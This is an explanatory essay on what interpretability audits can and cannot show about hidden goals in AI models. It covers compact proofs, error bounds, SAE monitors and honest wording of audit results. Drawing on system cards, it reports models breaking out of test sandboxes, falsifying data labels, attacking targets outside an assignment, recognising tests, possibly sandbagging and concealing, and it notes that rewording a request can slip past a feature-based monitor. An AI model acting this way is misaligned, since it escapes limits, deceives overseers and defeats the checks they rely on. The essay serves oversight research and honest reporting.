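Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and the parts that researchers understand put the correct answer ahead by 3 units. The researchers can't explain the remaining parts, but they know from the weights that each can change the lead by at most 0.5. For example, a part might multiply a number between −1 and 1 by 0.5. Four unexplained parts could reduce the lead by at most 2, so the network will give the correct answer whatever those parts are for, but ten could reduce it by 5 and might reverse the answer.

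Ten parts could reverse the answer, but that doesn't make a reversal likely. If each part were independently and equally likely to add or subtract 0.5, the wrong answer would come out ahead only about 1% of the time, and the two would tie about 4% of the time. A failed worst-case argument leaves researchers without a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the model has a fault.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to prove how accurate some very small networks were. They trained 151 one-layer networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

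They first worked out how the networks did it. Each network gave a number about 3.4 times as much attention for every increase of 1 in its value, then copied the number that received the most attention. Several other parts of the calculation seemed to contribute very little.

There are only about 17 million possible inputs, so the researchers could get the exact accuracy by running the network on all of them, which requires no understanding of how it works. They then used their explanation to find shorter proofs. One checks only inputs with at most three different numbers and assumes the numbers come in the worst possible order. The shortest proofs also simplify the calculation inside the network and assume that whatever the simplification leaves out lowers the accuracy as much as it could.

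| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use much more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for combining worst cases more carefully | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are the same in every row, and they are almost always right. The last proof guarantees only 34.9% because its assumptions are more pessimistic. Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of a similar length tended to guarantee more when the simplified version was closer to the real network. A worst-case bound can therefore serve as a test of how good an explanation is.

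### Why the errors compound

Small uncertainties can add up and make a guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues could replace one important calculation, the product of several tables of weights, with a much simpler one and lose very little. But when they simplified each table separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the largest possible error became orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the resulting proof guaranteed practically nothing.

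The problem gets worse with more layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how the bound grows, which in simpler notation is:

error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer can double an error and adds 0.1 of its own, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 0.7 after three. After five layers it is 3.1, and an error that large could overturn a lead of 3 units. After ten it is about 102.

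In a real network, many of these errors would probably cancel out or shrink, but to use this in a proof, researchers would have to show why it happens. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation that a person could understand. If so, researchers might remain unable to write worst-case proofs about deep networks, even harmless ones. They suggest that researchers might instead estimate what typically happens, which would be weaker than a proof but much closer to the networks' real behaviour.

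### Whether the method has scaled

Later in 2024, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* applied compact proofs to networks that had learned more complicated tasks, such as combining two rearrangements of five objects. Earlier researchers had given two explanations of how such networks work. The new paper turned both of these and a third explanation of its own into proofs, and the third gave better guarantees with shorter proofs. This is progress in comparing explanations, but the networks were still tiny.

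In both of these studies, people wrote the proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, which resembles an SAE but uses one list of features for many layers at once. Its main experiments used a 33-million-weight model that writes simple children's stories. The method gave meaningful bounds within a single layer of one type, but the errors were too large to guarantee anything useful about the whole model.

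*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) bounds how far an SAE's reconstruction can depart from the real activations when someone rewords the input. This matters if people use an SAE to monitor a model. In one example, features for growing a pathogen were active for a request about cultures, but after a small change of wording, the most active features concerned workplace culture. A monitor that relied on the pathogen features would have let the reworded request through.

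The researchers took a sentence and built a region of possible activations around versions of it with different synonyms. A program then calculated an upper limit on the SAE's error anywhere in that region. For GPT-2, the limits were larger in later layers. The errors the researchers could actually produce were larger there too, so an overly cautious calculation wasn't the only reason for the larger limits. Retraining one SAE using these limits reduced its worst-case error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 after rewording. This may be partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to wording, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next word 21% of the time.

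Ladner and Althoff have a plan for combining the guarantees for each layer into one for the whole model, but the regions they can handle are still too small. So as of 2026, researchers can put worst-case limits on toy networks and on single layers of small language models, but not on a whole chatbot.

Even with bigger proofs, Gross and colleagues' method could prove things only about behaviour that somebody has defined precisely. "Picks the largest number" is easy to define, but nobody has a formal definition of "has no hidden goal" that a program could check against a network's weights.

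Limiting what a model can do is often easier than limiting what its unexplained parts contribute. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends treating an AI system somewhat like an untrusted insider in a company, with restricted access and monitoring that should work even if the system has the wrong goals. For example, if separate software limits a customer-service model to 100 refunds a day of at most $50 each, the model can't refund more than $5,000 a day, whatever its goals are. This limit holds only if the model can't alter that software or persuade an employee to raise the cap. Barrett and colleagues count attacks on the safeguards themselves among the risks that a safety case has to consider.

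## How to report what is known and unknown

A company that limits the refunds a model can issue because it can't be sure of the model's goals will eventually have to explain what it knows to customers, regulators or its own staff. It could mislead them with true statements. "Our auditors found no hidden goals" and "nobody fully understands how this model works" may both be true of the same model, but they leave very different impressions.

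### What readers need

Suppose auditors search a coding assistant for hidden goals and find none. To judge this result, readers need to know:

1. which version of the model the auditors examined, in which layers and on which inputs
2. what method they used, with its measured hit rate and false-positive rate
3. how much they could explain, and what that is a share of
4. what they found
5. what they didn't examine
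6. how far the result should change anyone's estimate that the model has a hidden goal

Versions with similar names can behave very differently. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a restricted space for running code), and most of the tasks could not be solved without escaping it. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A reader told only that the model was "Mythos" could misjudge this rate by a factor of 12.

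The inputs used in testing matter just as much. If an auditor had tested the Bird Labs model only as a free customer, readers would need to know that before relying on a clean result.

Readers need a search's hit rate to tell whether it was thorough or weak, because either kind may find nothing. They also need its false-positive rate to tell whether a flag is alarming or routine.

Auditors who report a percentage should say what it is a percentage of. "We can explain 92% of the model" suggests that a goal would have to fit into the other 8%, but the figure may only be the share of variance explained in one layer. Auditors should name the layer and the text used for the measurement, and give the figure both with and without any dominant direction that inflates it.

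The findings should include oddities that the auditors investigated and dismissed, so that others can check whether they were right. Anthropic did this in its report on Claude Opus 4.6. A model that had learned to underperform on purpose might start doing worse at some tasks during training, so researchers looked for score drops across about 200 tasks and found eight. They could explain six. The other two concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and Anthropic wrote that it didn't clearly understand them, although a brief investigation suggested harmless variation.

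If auditors don't list what they didn't examine, readers who trust them will assume they examined everything, and others may suspect they were avoiding something. Such a list also helps the next auditors decide where to start.

Readers left to interpret a result themselves may badly misjudge it. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance of a hidden goal might lower that estimate to zero on hearing that auditors found nothing, when the evidence supports only a drop to 0.6%. Auditors can state the factor by which the result multiplies the odds without choosing a prior for anyone, and readers can apply that factor to their own initial estimate.

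### Four ways to word a clean result

Suppose the auditors' method finds 40% of hidden goals and flags 2% of harmless models. They could describe their clean result in several ways:

| Wording | What the writer has to be able to show | Is it justified here? |
|---|---|---|
| "The model has no hidden goals" | The search would have found practically any hidden goal | No |
| "We found no hidden goals" | Somebody searched and found none | Yes |
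| "There is no evidence of hidden goals" | Nobody has any observation that makes a hidden goal more likely | Yes, if nobody else has found any |
| "Hidden goals cannot be ruled out" | The evidence falls short of proof | Yes |

So the auditors can truthfully choose between a sentence that sounds comforting and one that sounds ominous.

The statement "There is no evidence of hidden goals" would also be true if nobody had looked for them. A developer could say it on the day training finished, whether or not the model had a hidden goal, so it gives readers no reason to change their estimate of how likely one is. It reassures people because they assume someone searched and found nothing.

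Taken strictly, "no evidence of a hidden goal" means not even weak evidence. A scrupulous developer would have to stop saying it after finding any, such as an unusual group of unlabelled features, even though the model would still very probably be harmless. The phrase also leaves out evidence against a hidden goal, such as a good search that found no sign of one.

"Hidden goals cannot be ruled out" can suggest that an audit found signs of them. When a doctor says that cancer can't be ruled out, the patient assumes that something showed up on the scan, because doctors don't say this to everyone. But auditors could say that hidden goals can't be ruled out for every large language model in use. If the probability of a hidden goal were 1% before an audit, a clean result from a search with a 99% hit rate would lower it to about 0.01%, and the statement would be true both before and after. Someone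 who already knows that interpretability is incomplete learns nothing from it.

"We found no hidden goals" is better because it describes something that people did, but its value depends on how they searched. The auditors could make it more useful to readers by adding, "Our method finds about 40% of the goals that researchers plant in test models, so this result lowers the odds of a hidden goal by about two fifths."

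### What a count of zero can show

Auditors often look for a particular behaviour, such as concealing an error, and never see it. They can then use a simple rule to estimate how often the behaviour could still be happening.

Suppose a model conceals an error in a share *p* of conversations. The chance that *n* independent conversations contain no such case is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing nothing, set this equal to 0.05:

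(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If auditors see no concealed errors in 3,000 conversations, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the real rate were above 0.1%, a sample of this size would contain at least one case more than 95% of the time. The same rule gives an upper limit of 1% for the drug trial with 300 patients and no liver damage.

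The rule assumes that the conversations are independent. If the 3,000 conversations were 100 small variations on each of 30 scenarios, and the scenario determined how the model behaved, the auditors would have only 30 independent samples and an upper limit of about 10%.

The upper limit of 3/*n* for *n* conversations also holds only if the auditors would notice every case. If they would notice only a share *h* of cases, the limit becomes 3/(*nh*). If they would notice 40% of cases, finding none in 3,000 conversations gives an upper limit of 0.25%.

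Most importantly, the limit applies only to inputs like those in the sample. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, so the upper limit is 0.015%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in the basic version of the task, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, which is more than ten times that limit.

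Tests may also differ from real use in ways that a model can detect. Anthropic measured how strongly different conversations activated directions in Claude Opus 4.8 that are related to being tested. If tests and real sessions had scored alike, about half of the tests would have scored no higher than the median real session. Only about 30% of the most realistic tests, which researchers had built from real sessions, scored that low.

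The rule also doesn't limit the probability that a model has a hidden goal. Suppose a goal affects only conversations about one company, which make up one in 100,000. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would have only about a 3% chance of including any of them. The auditors could correctly report that the model misbehaves in fewer than 0.1% of conversations even though it has a hidden goal.

### What Anthropic publishes about model internals

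Developers usually publish their safety findings in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) both describe analyses of the model's activations. Four of these show what such accounts include and leave out:

| Model and question | What researchers examined | What they reported | What the account leaves out |
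|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6: did training change its features in worrying ways? | The SAE features whose activity rose or fell most between several stages of training | No particularly concerning patterns | How many features they inspected, and out of how many |
| Opus 4.6: did it silently recognise a test? | Activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript of a blackmail scenario | Very high rates of recognition | How often the tool reports recognition that isn't there |
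| Opus 4.8: did training produce bad behaviour? | Sampled training transcripts, using features for concepts chosen in advance | Several kinds, including cheating on tasks | How many transcripts they sampled, and what share of bad behaviour the method catches |
| Opus 4.8: did it silently think about how a grader would score it? | Activations at 50 random tokens in each of tens of thousands of training episodes | Yes, unprompted, in about 5% of episodes | Measured error rates for the tools |

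Anthropic discloses many of the limits. It warns that the 5% figure may be too low, because the researchers read so few tokens, and that it is an average over training, which may not describe the finished model. It doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. It also says that it used an earlier version of Opus 4.8 to measure awareness of being tested, and that its interventions made the model's output worse, which makes their results harder to interpret.

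The blackmail scenario shows why the missing error rates matter. Anthropic counted a transcript as showing silent recognition if the tool's output mentioned a test at any of the 50 tokens. If the output wrongly mentioned a test at 2% of tokens, the tool would flag 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of transcripts in which the model didn't recognise a test. Weakening a direction related to being tested made these readings much less common, so they probably weren't all mistakes, but this doesn't show how many were.

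The missing hit rates matter more to a reader who wants to know about hidden goals. Researchers monitored concepts in Opus 4.8 that included deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. A model that quietly favoured one company might not strongly activate the features for any of these concepts. Anthropic could measure the hit rate for such a goal by training it into a copy of the model and running the same monitoring.

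The feature comparison used on Opus 4.6 has at least one known success. The same analysis of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, revealed a large increase in its awareness of being tested. So the method can find an important change, but one success doesn't establish how often it would find others.

None of these four accounts includes how much of the activations the SAE could reconstruct. This is a smaller omission, because readers wouldn't learn much about the model's goals even from an accurate figure.

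Anthropic worded the negative result of its search for sandbagging in Opus 4.6 carefully. Another Claude model read 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, and a researcher checked the ones it flagged. They found no "explicit" sandbagging. If the grader noticed every case, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of explicit sandbagging at 0.3%. But the transcripts came from several versions of the model, and if only 250 came from the finished one, the limit for that version would be 1.2%. Anthropic adds that subtle sandbagging which the model never put into words "could easily go undetected". Reporting both the count of zero and this caveat helps keep readers from being too alarmed or too reassured.

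### What OpenAI publishes, and the newest cards

OpenAI's alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) rely on the model's actions and its written reasoning. OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives, including monitoring activations.

In its largest test, OpenAI had Astra write a new final reply to each of 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI staff, with simulated tools. A monitor rated the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 4, the closest of these to a hidden goal, means that an action seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, for actions such as using a secret key without permission, and none at level 4.

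The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 18,000 for replies that the monitor would rate at level 4. The limit for replies that deserve that rating could be higher, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and it reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there. If the monitor caught half of the replies that deserve level 4, the limit would be about 1 in 9,000. OpenAI says it tested the monitor on artificial cases but doesn't give the results alongside the count, so readers can't adjust the limit for missed replies.

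In one test, researchers planted services that Astra could attack to cheat on very difficult hacking problems, and Astra never attacked them. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a note that seeing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The UK AI Security Institute did see failures in its simulated hacking tasks, where Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions forbade internet access more explicitly, Astra did this in two of 500 runs.

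In the card's clearest statement about belief, Apollo says it believes the low rates of misbehaviour it saw are not substantial evidence about whether Astra is aligned or misaligned, so they should barely change a reader's odds. Its testing lasted three days, and at the highest reasoning setting Astra mentioned being tested in about half of the samples. OpenAI similarly admits that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", according to a passage quoted by Transformer, which implies a detection rate of roughly zero.

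The figures for GPT-6 Astra describe an older version, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 eight days earlier. Anthropic judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low, as Help Net Security reports, but disclosed that the model more often suspected it was being tested than any other recent Claude model did. In Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, Anthropic acknowledges that the model is better at concealment than earlier ones in several tests, especially when nobody can see its reasoning. The company still thinks the model's scores for covert action are low enough to support safety claims that depend on catching harmful actions. This claim is about whether the model could act harmfully without being caught, so it could be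 correct even if the model had a hidden goal.

Readers can't turn "low risk" into a probability of a hidden goal, because risk also depends on what the model could do and which safeguards are in place. Two people who put that probability at 5% and 0.1% could both call the risk low if they trusted the safeguards.

### Asking the model

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives several reasons not to treat a model's answer to "Do you have hidden goals?" as a report from the best-informed source, though many people will.

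Some models don't disclose what they have done or been told to do. In the 2025 experiment where researchers put hidden objectives in a model's instructions, the model never admitted to one until they trained it to report on itself. In Apollo's tests, Astra sometimes repeated false claims when a human questioned it, or failed to correct labels it had falsified.

A model may also be unable to describe what is happening inside it. During training, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that a triangle had an area of 24 cm² but kept writing 48. It complained in its reasoning that a demon had possessed it. Anthropic found a feature for saying "48" that was active while the model was still reading the problem. Training had mistakenly rewarded the answer 48, and the model had apparently memorised it. The model may have been joking about the demon, but it never mentions the real cause in the published excerpt.

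Relevant information in a model's activations may not reach its answer. When asked to describe an image that had not been attached, Claude Opus 4.8 made up a description. A feature for missing attachments was active during its reasoning, but the model never mentioned in that reasoning that the image was missing. Anthropic calls such cases "knowing dishonesty", but notes that the motive need not be strategic.

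Consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate either. When asked in various ways, Opus 4.6 put the probability that it was conscious at 15–20%, but it was unsure where that estimate came from or whether it was valid. Before the model's release, Anthropic also interviewed three copies of it about its preferences and moral status. Some had access to drafts of the system card or to the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, so their answers may partly have reflected those documents. Anthropic calls such interviews an imperfect way to learn a model's views.

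Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 97% of models with hidden goals deny having one, and so do 99% of harmless models. If a model initially has a 1% probability of having a hidden goal, a denial would lower that probability only to 0.98%. An admission would triple the odds and raise the probability to about 2.9%, so the admission would be worth investigating but would still probably be false.

Self-reports can become much more useful if researchers train models to give them and then measure how often the reports are right, as they did in the 2025 experiment. But that success may not carry over to goals a model acquired in training.

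A plain "no" therefore claims more than a model can support. "I may have hidden goals that nobody has discovered" is true, but it would be just as true of a harmless model, so it has the same fault as "hidden goals cannot be ruled out". A more accurate answer would be:

> I don't know of any hidden goals in myself, but my saying so is weak evidence that I have none. I may not be able to report everything that affects my behaviour, and a model with a hidden goal might tell you the same thing. People who can examine me can get better evidence by testing me, although they can't yet explain everything I do.

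A developer could train all its models to answer like this. The answer would then be good advice about how to treat self-reports, but it would no longer be evidence about the model that gave it.

### An honest report and a misleading one

Here is an honest report on an invented audit of a coding assistant called Heron:

> We searched Heron 3.1 (4 May release) for hidden goals, using English coding conversations, and found none. Our method found 20 of 50 goals planted in test models and flagged one of 50 harmless models. Finding none therefore multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by about 0.6, which would lower a 1% estimate to 0.6%. If natural goals are harder to find than planted ones, the reduction is smaller. In layer 20 of 48, our sparse autoencoder explained 92% of the variance, or 71% with the dominant direction excluded. We tested the effects of 400 of its 65,000 features. It reconstructed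 activations unusually poorly on questions about one database company, but equally poorly on questions about other obscure companies. Reviewers saw no concealed errors in 3,000 random conversations. They notice 80% of planted errors, so the 95% upper limit on the rate of conversations with concealed errors is about 1 in 800. We did not examine other layers, other languages or tasks lasting over an hour.

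Heron's marketing department could turn the same facts into this:

> Independent experts have looked inside Heron and found no evidence of hidden goals. Their tools explain 92% of its activity. In 3,000 real conversations, they didn't see Heron conceal any errors. They also investigated one unusual pattern and found an innocent explanation.

Each sentence has some basis in the audit, but none tells customers that the search missed 30 of the 50 planted goals. "Heron" without a version number seems to cover every future release, and "its activity" seems to describe the whole model, though the figure is for the variance in one layer. A hostile journalist could use the same audit to write that experts have left more than 99% of Heron's features untested, that their search misses most hidden goals, and that they cannot rule out deception. Readers of either version would not learn that the audit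 lowered the probability of a hidden goal from 1% to 0.6%.
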